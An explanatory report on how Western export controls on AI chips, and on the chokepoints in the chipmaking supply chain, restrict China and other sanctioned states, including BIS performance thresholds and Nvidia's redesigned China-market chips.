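# Western control of the AI chip supply chain as a barrier to sanctioned states

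## How AI chips are made and what an export control does

An AI chip is a processor for training or running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands design and manufacture most advanced AI chips and build the machines used to make them. Since October 2022 the US government has used that position to create a barrier by requiring exporters to get its permission before sending advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to China. Similar rules cover Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. China gets most of the attention because it is the only target with a large chip industry of its own.

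### Why AI needs so many chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to train Grok 4. A hundred thousand H100s would need about a month, and longer in practice because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

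Developers have bought or rented chips by the tens of thousands. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, says OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4 (2023) on a reported 25,000 newer ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra, in 2026, was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*.

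Running a model takes chips too. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half its computing power for research and training and the other half to serve its users, who now number around a billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A country that manages to get enough chips to train one strong model can then run only as many copies as those chips allow.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the rated arithmetic speed of one H100. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, or about four per chip. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, should produce 1.5 million, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over half a unit per chip. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4% as much computing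 power. H100-equivalents don't account for differences in memory, networking or software. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so the gap in actual use is probably wider than these figures.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Juniewicz and You report in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, a shipment of fixed size, smuggled or licensed, shrinks by more than half each year as a share of new supply.

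### From design file to data centre

Nvidia designs the H100, and other companies manufacture it. Nvidia's engineers set performance targets, turn them into an abstract model of the circuit, and use electronic design automation software to translate that model into a physical layout. This work takes a year or longer, and they design for one particular factory. The foundry (a company that manufactures other firms' designs, in this case TSMC of Taiwan) gives them a process design kit, which contains the information they need to design for one of its production processes. A designer that loses access to a foundry therefore can't simply send the same files to another one.

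A process node is one generation of that manufacturing technology. Each node is named by a number of nanometres, and a smaller number means that more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, fit into the same area. TSMC's N3P node, of the 3-nanometre generation, fits roughly 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits 113 million on the best node it has in mass production, according to Epoch AI.

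The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 millimetres across. In a step called lithography, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light onto it through a photomask, a plate that holds the circuit pattern like a stencil. Developing the coating leaves gaps in it, and other machines etch away the material beneath the gaps. The foundry repeats this cycle, adding new materials each time, to build the transistors and then the metal wiring above them. The process takes hundreds of steps, almost all automatic, and contamination or a faulty machine can ruin the result.

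The wafer is then cut into rectangles called dies. The logic die, which does the arithmetic, can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, and even below that limit, a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei seems to have responded by using smaller dies. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is SMIC's yield, the share of dies that work.

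A fast logic die is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by placing a stack of memory dies, joined by vertical connections through the silicon, right beside the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. By the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of what the four leading US designers spent on chip components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

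Packaging joins these parts. For AI chips, TSMC uses a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Packaging for older products mostly meant adding a protective cover and some connectors. The H100 has one logic die with six HBM stacks around it, though most versions use only five. Its successor, Blackwell, has two large logic dies and eight stacks. People in the industry use "chip" for both the bare die and the finished package. For counting and controlling AI chips, the relevant unit is the package with its memory.

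The finished chips go onto circuit boards, the boards into servers and the servers into racks. NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 system links 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors so that they work as one machine. A data centre also needs network switches, storage, cooling, a power supply and a building. Users often rent this equipment from its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, and a customer in another country can do the same.

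Some of these steps are much more specific to AI than others. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Much of the remaining logic went into phones and personal computers. A ban on HBM sales therefore affects little besides AI chips, whereas a ban on advanced logic needs a way to distinguish AI chips from phone processors.

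### How an export control works

An export control prohibits certain exports unless they are licensed. US controls are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which empowers BIS to list controlled items, forbid unauthorised exports of them and require licences, according to the legal section of BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An exporter has to work out what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

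BIS lists advanced AI chips under the code 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance, a measure of computing power. BIS also sorts destination countries into groups. The most relevant is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Hong Kong counts as part of China, but Macau is outside the group, so the chip rules name it separately. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to ship to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS cited the risk of diversion, the movement of chips from their declared buyer to a forbidden one.

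An export can require a licence because of who will use it, even if the destination is harmless. A company needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, as BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified US-controlled goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* describes one set of additions. BIS listed some because they might pass goods on to Huawei, others for supplying electronics that went into Iranian drones and missiles, and others over abuses in Xinjiang. For all 36, it required a licence for every item subject to US export rules, including goods that normally don't need one.

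A buyer that needs a US export licence may still get one. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to approve; under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application. The rules for the Nvidia H200, which is roughly an H100 with more memory, depend on the buyer. A German company with a German parent can buy one without a US licence, as long as it does not plan to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms. A buyer in Russia or Iran faces a presumption of denial. A buyer in Beijing did too until January 2026, when BIS moved to case-by-case review for H200s shipped from the United States, subject to a list of conditions. BIS did not change the rule for Chinese companies abroad, so a Chinese firm's German subsidiary now faces a stricter standard than its parent in China.

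Exporters who ship without a licence risk prosecution. The 2018 Act allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation. BIS can also impose civil fines and bar a firm from trading in US-controlled goods. The power to bar firms gives it some leverage over foreigners whom American courts are unlikely to try. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

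Sellers do much of the daily work of export control, and they have to know their own products and customers. In 2023 one commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand its 2022 rules, and that smaller firms would either break them unknowingly or turn away legal business to be safe. BIS disagreed that only specialists could fully understand the rules, but it simplified the chip definition and published five new "red flags", or warning signs of a suspicious order.

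### Who controls, who is controlled, and why

"Western" here refers loosely to the governments whose export controls form the barrier: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and a few other European countries whose firms supply parts to the others. Each licenses exports from its own territory. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over some goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology.

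These governments do not always agree. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for access to AI chips. Industry and allied governments protested, BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. The disagreement is partly about money, because if one government forbids a sale and another allows it, the first country's firms lose the business and the buyer may still get the goods. In 2023 BIS said it shared concerns about unilateral controls that leave US companies on an "unlevel playing field".

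In this report, "sanctioned state" loosely means a state to which the US and its partners restrict AI chip exports, in practice the D:5 countries and Macau. Iran and North Korea are under near-total US trade embargoes, but most trade with China remains legal.

The declared aim is to limit what these states can do with computing power in war, intelligence and advanced AI. BIS (2023) wrote that the chips help in developing weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, and that China wants AI models trained on them in order to surpass the United States and its allies militarily. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that exporters who apply to sell H200s to China must ensure the chips will not serve military, intelligence or weapons purposes. Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the target more broadly,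 as Chinese companies' ability to develop and deploy frontier AI (the most capable models) for military and civilian purposes. The American government also wants to sell its technology abroad, and in its latest statement BIS (2026) coupled the protection of sensitive technology with "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

These statements reflect goals that people often confuse: denying a state chips entirely, slowing a rival down, and keeping a lead over it. These goals call for different rules, and a policy can achieve one without achieving another.

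If the goal of an export control is to deny a country AI chips, every chip that gets through is a failure. The presumption of denial for Russia and Iran fits this goal. Denial can only partly work against China, because even a perfect ban on foreign chips would leave it the chips Huawei makes, unless the ban also covered the machines used to make those chips and the memory that goes into them.

Slowing a rival is a more modest goal, and it depends heavily on timing. BIS defended the short notice of its 2022 rules by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts. Judging whether the controls slowed China requires estimating how fast it would have advanced without them, which nobody can observe.

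A government can sell chips to a rival and keep its lead in computing if its own capacity grows fast enough. BIS framed the January 2026 rule this way. The rule's conditions are meant to ensure that the buyer country's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", and exporters may send China and Macau at most one unit of a product for every two that go to American customers.

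If Nvidia sold China one million H200s in 2026, each worth about one H100-equivalent, China's new supply that year would more than double on Epoch AI's estimates, from 880,000 H100-equivalents made by Huawei to 1.88 million in total. Nvidia's remaining output of 22 million would still be almost twelve times China's supply, compared with 26 times without the sale. This comparison is rough because it omits smuggled chips and other Chinese makers, and treats all of Nvidia's remaining output as staying in the United States. An official who wants to keep a lead could tolerate the sale, but it would be a serious defeat for one who wants to slow China down.

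## Which countries and firms control each step

A chokepoint is a supply-chain step controlled by so few firms that their governments can deny it to others. The AI chip supply chain has several, in different countries. American firms design most AI chips and sell most of the software for designing them. TSMC manufactures nearly all of the chips, mainly in Taiwan. The two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are South Korean. A Dutch company is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. The US government can therefore block access to some steps alone but needs other governments' help with the rest.

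### Who holds what

The shares in the table below don't all measure the same thing. For chip design, Voronoi's *Ranked* compares the computing power each firm shipped in the last quarter of 2025. For design software, *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) compares revenue. The foundry figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*, for the third quarter of 2026, and the HBM figures from its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, for the second quarter. The figures for packaging and EUV machines come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* and *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Those for older lithography and for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer, come from closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026) and are rough guides at best, because closelooknet is an anonymous website.

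| Step | Main firms and shares | Home countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | US, China | Voronoi |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, over 85% together | US, Germany | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Foundry, all chips | TSMC 75%, Samsung 6%, SMIC 5% | Taiwan, South Korea, China | Counterpoint Research |
| Foundry, advanced chips | TSMC about 90% | Taiwan | Epoch AI |
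| AI packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC, nearly all | Taiwan | Epoch AI |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | South Korea, US | Counterpoint Research |
| EUV lithography | ASML 100% | Netherlands | Epoch AI |
| Older (DUV) lithography | ASML over 60%; Nikon and Canon | Netherlands, Japan | closelooknet |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron; shares differ by tool | US, Japan | |
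| Photoresist | Japanese firms, over 90% together | Japan | closelooknet |

The four largest designers are all American, so US law reaches them directly, which matters more for export control than Nvidia's share. Google designs its chips, called TPUs, with Broadcom, another American firm. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That was twice the computing power shipped in the previous quarter. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecasts that Broadcom will keep 60% of the market for helping other companies design custom AI chips in 2027. Google keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centres, so foreign customers mostly rent them rather than import them.

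The three design-software firms owe their position to how their tools fit together. An engineer's description of a circuit passes through one program that turns it into standard components, another that places and wires them, and several that check the result. Synopsys has about 85% of the market for the first program at advanced nodes, and more than 90% for the program that checks timing. Siemens has over 85% for the program that checks a layout against the foundry's rules. A designer who replaces an early tool has to run every later step again. Foundries also accept only designs checked with particular tools, so a Chinese rival has to win over foundries as well as customers.

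Estimates of the three firms' combined share vary. TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Slash 10% of Workforce After $35 Billion Ansys Acquisition* (2025) puts it at 75%. The estimates probably differ partly because Kundojjala and colleagues count Ansys, which makes simulation software, as part of Synopsys.

Estimates of foundry market share depend even more on what analysts include. Counterpoint Research's 75% figure for TSMC covers every chip that foundries make for other firms, including simple ones for cars and televisions. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expects TSMC to have 44% of a broader market that also includes chips companies make for themselves. TSMC's 90% share of advanced manufacturing is the relevant figure for AI.

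Packaging is a chokepoint only for AI chips. China has 25% of ordinary packaging and testing and the US has 20%, according to an undated overview by MacroPolo, and the Chinese firm JCET is one of the three leaders, along with ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the US. TSMC is quickly expanding its CoWoS packaging for AI chips. It could process 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. Its target for 2026 is 125,000, according to Zeng.

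There are still only three HBM makers, though their market shares have shifted a lot. SK Hynix's share fell from 64% to 50% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. Buyers want more HBM than the three can make. A seller who can't meet demand elsewhere loses little by turning away a Chinese customer, so its home government can more easily accept a ban on HBM sales to China while the shortage lasts.

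ASML builds its EUV machines from parts that also have very few makers. Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany supplies all the optics, according to longform.social's commentary on ASML's annual report. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser that turns tin droplets into a plasma, which emits the EUV light. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, developed the light source. Anyone copying the machine would have to reproduce all these components, and the American parts help the US government claim authority over a Dutch firm's exports.

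The other toolmakers get less public attention and are harder to control as a group. Applied Materials and Lam make tools that deposit and etch thin layers of material, KLA's tools inspect wafers for defects, and Tokyo Electron's coat wafers with photoresist and develop it, among other things. Some of these products overlap, so if the US banned sales and Japan did not, Tokyo Electron would gain some of the sales US firms lost. Applied Materials expects tighter rules to reduce its 2026 revenue by $600 million, according to *The AI Supply Chain Index* from the newsletter Market Memo.

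### Four tests of a usable chokepoint

To be usable for export control, a step needs few suppliers as well as a large market share. A substitute must also take years to build, officials must be able to count and trace the goods, and governments must be willing to act.

The number of governments with jurisdiction over chip suppliers matters more than the number of suppliers. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). This gave Nvidia and Apple more choice in principle, but it gave China no new supplier, because Intel is under American jurisdiction and Samsung is under South Korean jurisdiction. Western control would weaken much more if a new supplier emerged outside the coalition than if another emerged inside it.

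The best evidence on how long a substitute would take is the position of the closest Chinese firm at each step:

- Chip design: Huawei, about four years behind Nvidia in performance per chip, by Epoch AI's estimate.
- Design software: Empyrean and Univista, in an industry whose tools are moving from 28-nanometre towards 14-nanometre designs, according to TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025).
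- Foundry: SMIC, at half TSMC's transistor density, a gap that Epoch AI expects to last through 2030.
- Packaging: JCET, a leader in ordinary packaging but unproven in AI packages as large as TSMC's.
- HBM: CXMT, two generations behind.
- Lithography: Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, with no advanced Chinese machine likely until after 2030.
- Other tools: Naura and AMEC, which sell etching and deposition machines to Chinese factories; China is weaker in inspection.
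- Photoresist: Nata Opto-electronic, which makes resist for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

The size of the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips depends on the measure. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as much low-precision arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950. If Epoch AI is right to assume a price of around $20,000 for the Huawei chip, Nvidia's advantage per dollar is about 3.4 times, and the two chips may be level in memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. This uses more electricity and more chips, and Huawei is short of chips.

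Huawei's position in chip design also depends on foreign factories. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found memory from Samsung or SK Hynix in addition to the TSMC logic dies. Some of the apparent progress in Chinese chip design therefore comes from foreign-made parts that got past the controls, and Huawei has fewer of these left as it uses up its stockpiles.

Officials can count and trace some of these goods much more easily than others. Lithography machines are few and huge, so they are easier to track than HBM stacks, which are small and numerous. A foundry knows exactly how many wafers it makes, but a front company can hide whose design is on them. Software is the hardest to trace because anyone can copy it. However, Synopsys and Cadence now sell most of their tools by subscription, which helps the controlling country because a customer who stops paying loses access. Bottles of photoresist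 are easy to ship and hard to trace, but the chemical spoils within months, so a buyer can't stockpile it for long.

Design software also shows how a chokepoint can fail because a government won't keep it closed. The US restriction lasted less than six weeks, although on market share alone this should have been one of the strongest chokepoints in the chain. In May 2025 BIS told the three big firms to stop unlicensed sales of their software to China. Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May and another on 2 July that cancelled the restriction immediately. Siemens, whose letter was dated 23 May, announced that it had also restored its Chinese customers' access (Hemmelgarn, 2025, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*). The White House had traded the ban for a compromise on Chinese rare earths, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China*.

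The ratings below are rough judgements, and reasonable people would move several of them by a notch.

| Step | Few suppliers | Slow to replace | Easy to count and trace | Governments willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Strong | Medium | Weak | Medium |
| Design software | Strong | Medium | Weak | Weak |
| Advanced foundry | Strong | Strong | Medium | Strong |
| AI packaging | Strong | Medium | Medium | Medium |
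| HBM | Strong | Medium | Weak | Medium |
| EUV lithography | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| DUV lithography | Medium | Medium | Strong | Weak |
| Other tools | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Photoresist | Medium | Medium | Weak | Weak |

Governments' willingness to restrict DUV lithography is rated low because ASML still sells many machines to China. Of the machines it sold in 2025, 33% went to China, down from 41% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. These were older models, which Chinese factories use to make older kinds of chips and, with more difficulty, AI chips. The weak rating for photoresist is more speculative. Japan could do real damage by withholding it, but Chinese factories that make ordinary chips also need it, so a broad ban would affect far more than AI.

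### Why EUV machines are easier to control than finished chips

ASML sold 300 new lithography machines in 2025, only some of them EUV machines. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips that year, by Epoch AI's estimate, or 15,000 for every machine ASML sold. An EUV machine weighs 165 tons, and the top models cost €320 million to €400 million each, according to the investor feed Rallies' *ASML’s Q4 Bookings Double Estimates, Cementing EUV Monopoly with €320–€400M Machines*. A single official could keep a list of the owner and address of every EUV machine in the world, but nobody could do that for Nvidia's chips, which sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, fit in hand luggage and pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies before anyone uses them.

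Owners of lithography machines also need the maker's support after the sale. ASML earned €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, from servicing and upgrading customers' existing machines. Anyone who smuggled an EUV machine would have to install it and keep it running without ASML's engineers and spare parts. A smuggled GPU, by contrast, works as soon as someone puts it in a server. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Lithography machine owners don't depend entirely on the maker, though. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Chinese factories get some older DUV machines upgraded through the grey market.

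A smuggled EUV machine does harm for longer than a smuggled chip. Epoch AI found that developers typically stop using a chip to train frontier models about four years after its release, so a smuggled chip loses much of its value fairly soon, while a working EUV machine could keep printing new chips. A very low tolerance for leaks is therefore both sensible and achievable for EUV machines.

An EUV ban has two serious drawbacks. It acts slowly, because China can keep using its existing factories and falls behind only as others move to nodes it can't reach. It also restricts only the chips China makes, not those it imports, smuggles or rents. A ban on finished chips is easier to evade but takes effect within months, which is a reason to have both.

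### Weaponized interdependence

Political scientists call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence," after the title of a 2019 paper by Farrell and Newman. The paper argues that many networks grow unevenly, so that a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest and everyone else comes to depend on them. This contradicts the liberal view that globalization spreads power among many countries. A state with legal authority over the hubs can use others' dependence as a weapon if it also has "appropriate domestic institutions and norms" for doing so.

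A state that controls a network hub can watch what passes through it to gather information, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut an adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions, because American jurisdiction and institutions differed between the two cases. They found the pattern they expected.

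Much of this theory applies to AI chips. BIS is the kind of institution the theory requires, and exporters' records give it some of the information that the panopticon effect describes, such as who is ordering chips and through whom. American authority over the hubs is less complete than in the theory's simplest case, because only some of the main firms, such as Nvidia and Synopsys, are American. Washington has to influence TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML, which are foreign, by regulating their use of American technology or persuading their governments to act.

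The concentration also has a different cause. SWIFT is useful because other banks use it, so a new rival with no members would be of little use. Design software has some of the same advantage, since foundries and designers rely on the same tools. ASML's monopoly comes from decades of engineering and a chain of specialist suppliers, and its machines are only slightly more valuable to a customer because others use them. Replacing ASML is a very hard technical problem, but a state that tries doesn't have to persuade the rest of the world to switch. For China, a machine that only Chinese factories use could be enough.

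The United States also relies on Taiwan. Epoch AI traced chips through the economy and modelled both a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling. It estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the United States. This gives the United States an advantage, but it is still far from immune to disruption, and China has chokepoints of its own in rare earths.

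There is also some disagreement about the purpose of controlling the supply chain. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defined weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others". Denying technology to a rival is a different use, because it works only if the government is unwilling to lift the control, while bargaining requires a government that is prepared to lift it. The 2025 ban on design software worked as a bargaining chip, and for that reason it did almost nothing to block access to the technology.

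The main limit of this approach is that using a chokepoint gives the target a reason to replace it. After the ban, Chinese chip designers could no longer treat Synopsys as a normal supplier, because they knew Washington could cut off its tools by letter. Synopsys's revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell 22% in its 2025 financial year, as restrictions tightened and local firms took business in older kinds of chips. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, Synopsys's managers said that companies look for alternatives when it can't sell to them, and that "these alternatives are typically local EDA or IP companies".

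China has so far only partly replaced foreign chip design software. It met little more than 10% of its own demand in 2024, by TrendForce's estimate. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens still held more than 70% of the Chinese market when the US lifted its export curbs on their software, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

CXMT's share of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM stacks are built, rose from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026. This may not be a result of the controls, because Counterpoint Research also found that the whole DRAM market grew almost fivefold in that year, during a severe shortage in which any firm with memory to sell would have done well. SMIC has had a run of record quarters on strong local demand, but its share of the foundry market has stayed at 5% because TSMC is growing so fast.

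It's also hard to know how much of this effort the controls caused. China's government was funding a domestic chip industry under its Made in China 2025 programme years before the October 2022 rules. But the controls gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to accept worse local products, which had been hard to achieve with subsidies alone. New toolmakers and software firms need those early customers more than anything else to improve.

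Restricting a chokepoint is riskier when a substitute is close to ready. Local design software for older chips already exists, so even a short ban can shift customers to it permanently. China has had strong reason to build its own EUV lithography machine since it became clear that the Dutch government would not license one for export, but Epoch AI still doesn't expect Chinese factories to get past a 5-nanometre-class process this decade.

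## Setting the performance threshold for restricted chips

BIS needs a test that exporters can apply from a product's specifications, so that it can restrict AI chips without stopping trade in the processors for phones, laptops, games consoles and cars. It wrote its first test in October 2022, replaced it in 2023 and added to it in 2025. Both changes came after Nvidia had started selling Chinese customers chips that fell just outside the existing limits.

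### The formulas and the limits

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Most of an AI chip's work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

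MacTOPS is the peak number of these multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The industry counts each step as two operations, so an exporter can usually calculate TPP by multiplying the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter has to use the one that gives the highest TPP.

The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

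The applicable area includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that foundries use from about the 16-nanometre node down. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding a cheap die with older, planar transistors to the package.

A chip that meets any row of this table falls under the rule:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
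| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The summary of BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), lists no change to these numbers. The lower category, 3A090.b, is less strict because exporters of its data-centre chips can use a licence exception, created by BIS in 2023, that requires them to notify BIS before shipping. BIS lists much weaker chips, starting at 8 trillion operations a second, under a separate code, 3A991, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Most Chinese buyers can get those chips without a licence.

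These are the sums for four Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's published specifications:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Neither |

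The easiest mistake in calculating TPP is to use Nvidia's advertised speed, which often assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the rated figure. BIS counts only the ordinary, "dense" speed. The H100's dense 8-bit speed and its 16-bit speed with sparsity are both 1,979, so multiplying 1,979 by 16 instead of 8 gives twice the correct TPP. The dense 16-bit speeds give the same TPPs as the table (for the A100, 312 × 16 = 4,992). The H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's, which fits the "over six times" that McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

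The top category's limits appear to be based on the A100, which exceeds the TPP limit by only 4% and the performance density limit by 2%. The H20's TPP is 32 below the 2,400 limit.

The performance density threshold restricts designs that split a powerful chip into weaker ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4. Cutting it into ten would avoid the restriction, because each chip would have a TPP just under 1,600, and the density threshold doesn't apply below that level. The buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips to get the same computing power.

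BIS also exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the exemption doesn't cover it. Nvidia released a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, for Chinese gamers.

### How Nvidia redesigned its chips

The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a licence only for chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed multiplied by its bit length had to reach 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. The A100 met both conditions. The second made some sense, because chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results.

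Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, Nvidia only had to reduce one figure. Within about a month it announced the A800, an A100 with its connection speed cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The H800, an H100 cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, followed. Both kept all of the arithmetic speed that matters for AI. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that did much of the data transfer while the chips were calculating.

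In October 2023 BIS replaced the old tests with the TPP and density limits above. A TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip, so the A800 and H800, which had been sold legally for about a year, now needed licences.

Nvidia then sold the H20, which has a die as large as the H100's with most of its arithmetic capacity switched off. This lowers the TPP and, because the area stays the same, the density too. BIS no longer used the speed of the connection between chips as a criterion, so Nvidia could restore it to 900 GB/s, more than twice the H800's. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. On both measures, the new rule let Nvidia sell China a better chip than the old rule had.

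In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or input-output bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips). BIS did this by letter instead of amending the published list. A letter is quick, but other chip designers can't read it, and someone who checks only the list would wrongly conclude that these chips don't need a licence.

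Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 by reducing some functions of existing silicon, so it could produce them much faster than a new design. BIS took about a year to respond to the first two and about 18 months to respond to the weakness in the October 2023 rule. Designers will cut the features a rule measures and keep or improve the rest. A rule that restricts chips exceeding any one of several limits is therefore harder to design around than one that restricts only chips exceeding all of them.

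The January 2026 rule, under which BIS reviews some sales to China case by case, is harder to evade by redesigning a chip. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Applicants have to explain any change to a chip's specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. The rule also caps sales to China at one unit for every two sold to American customers, so a version made only for China could not be sold there at all.

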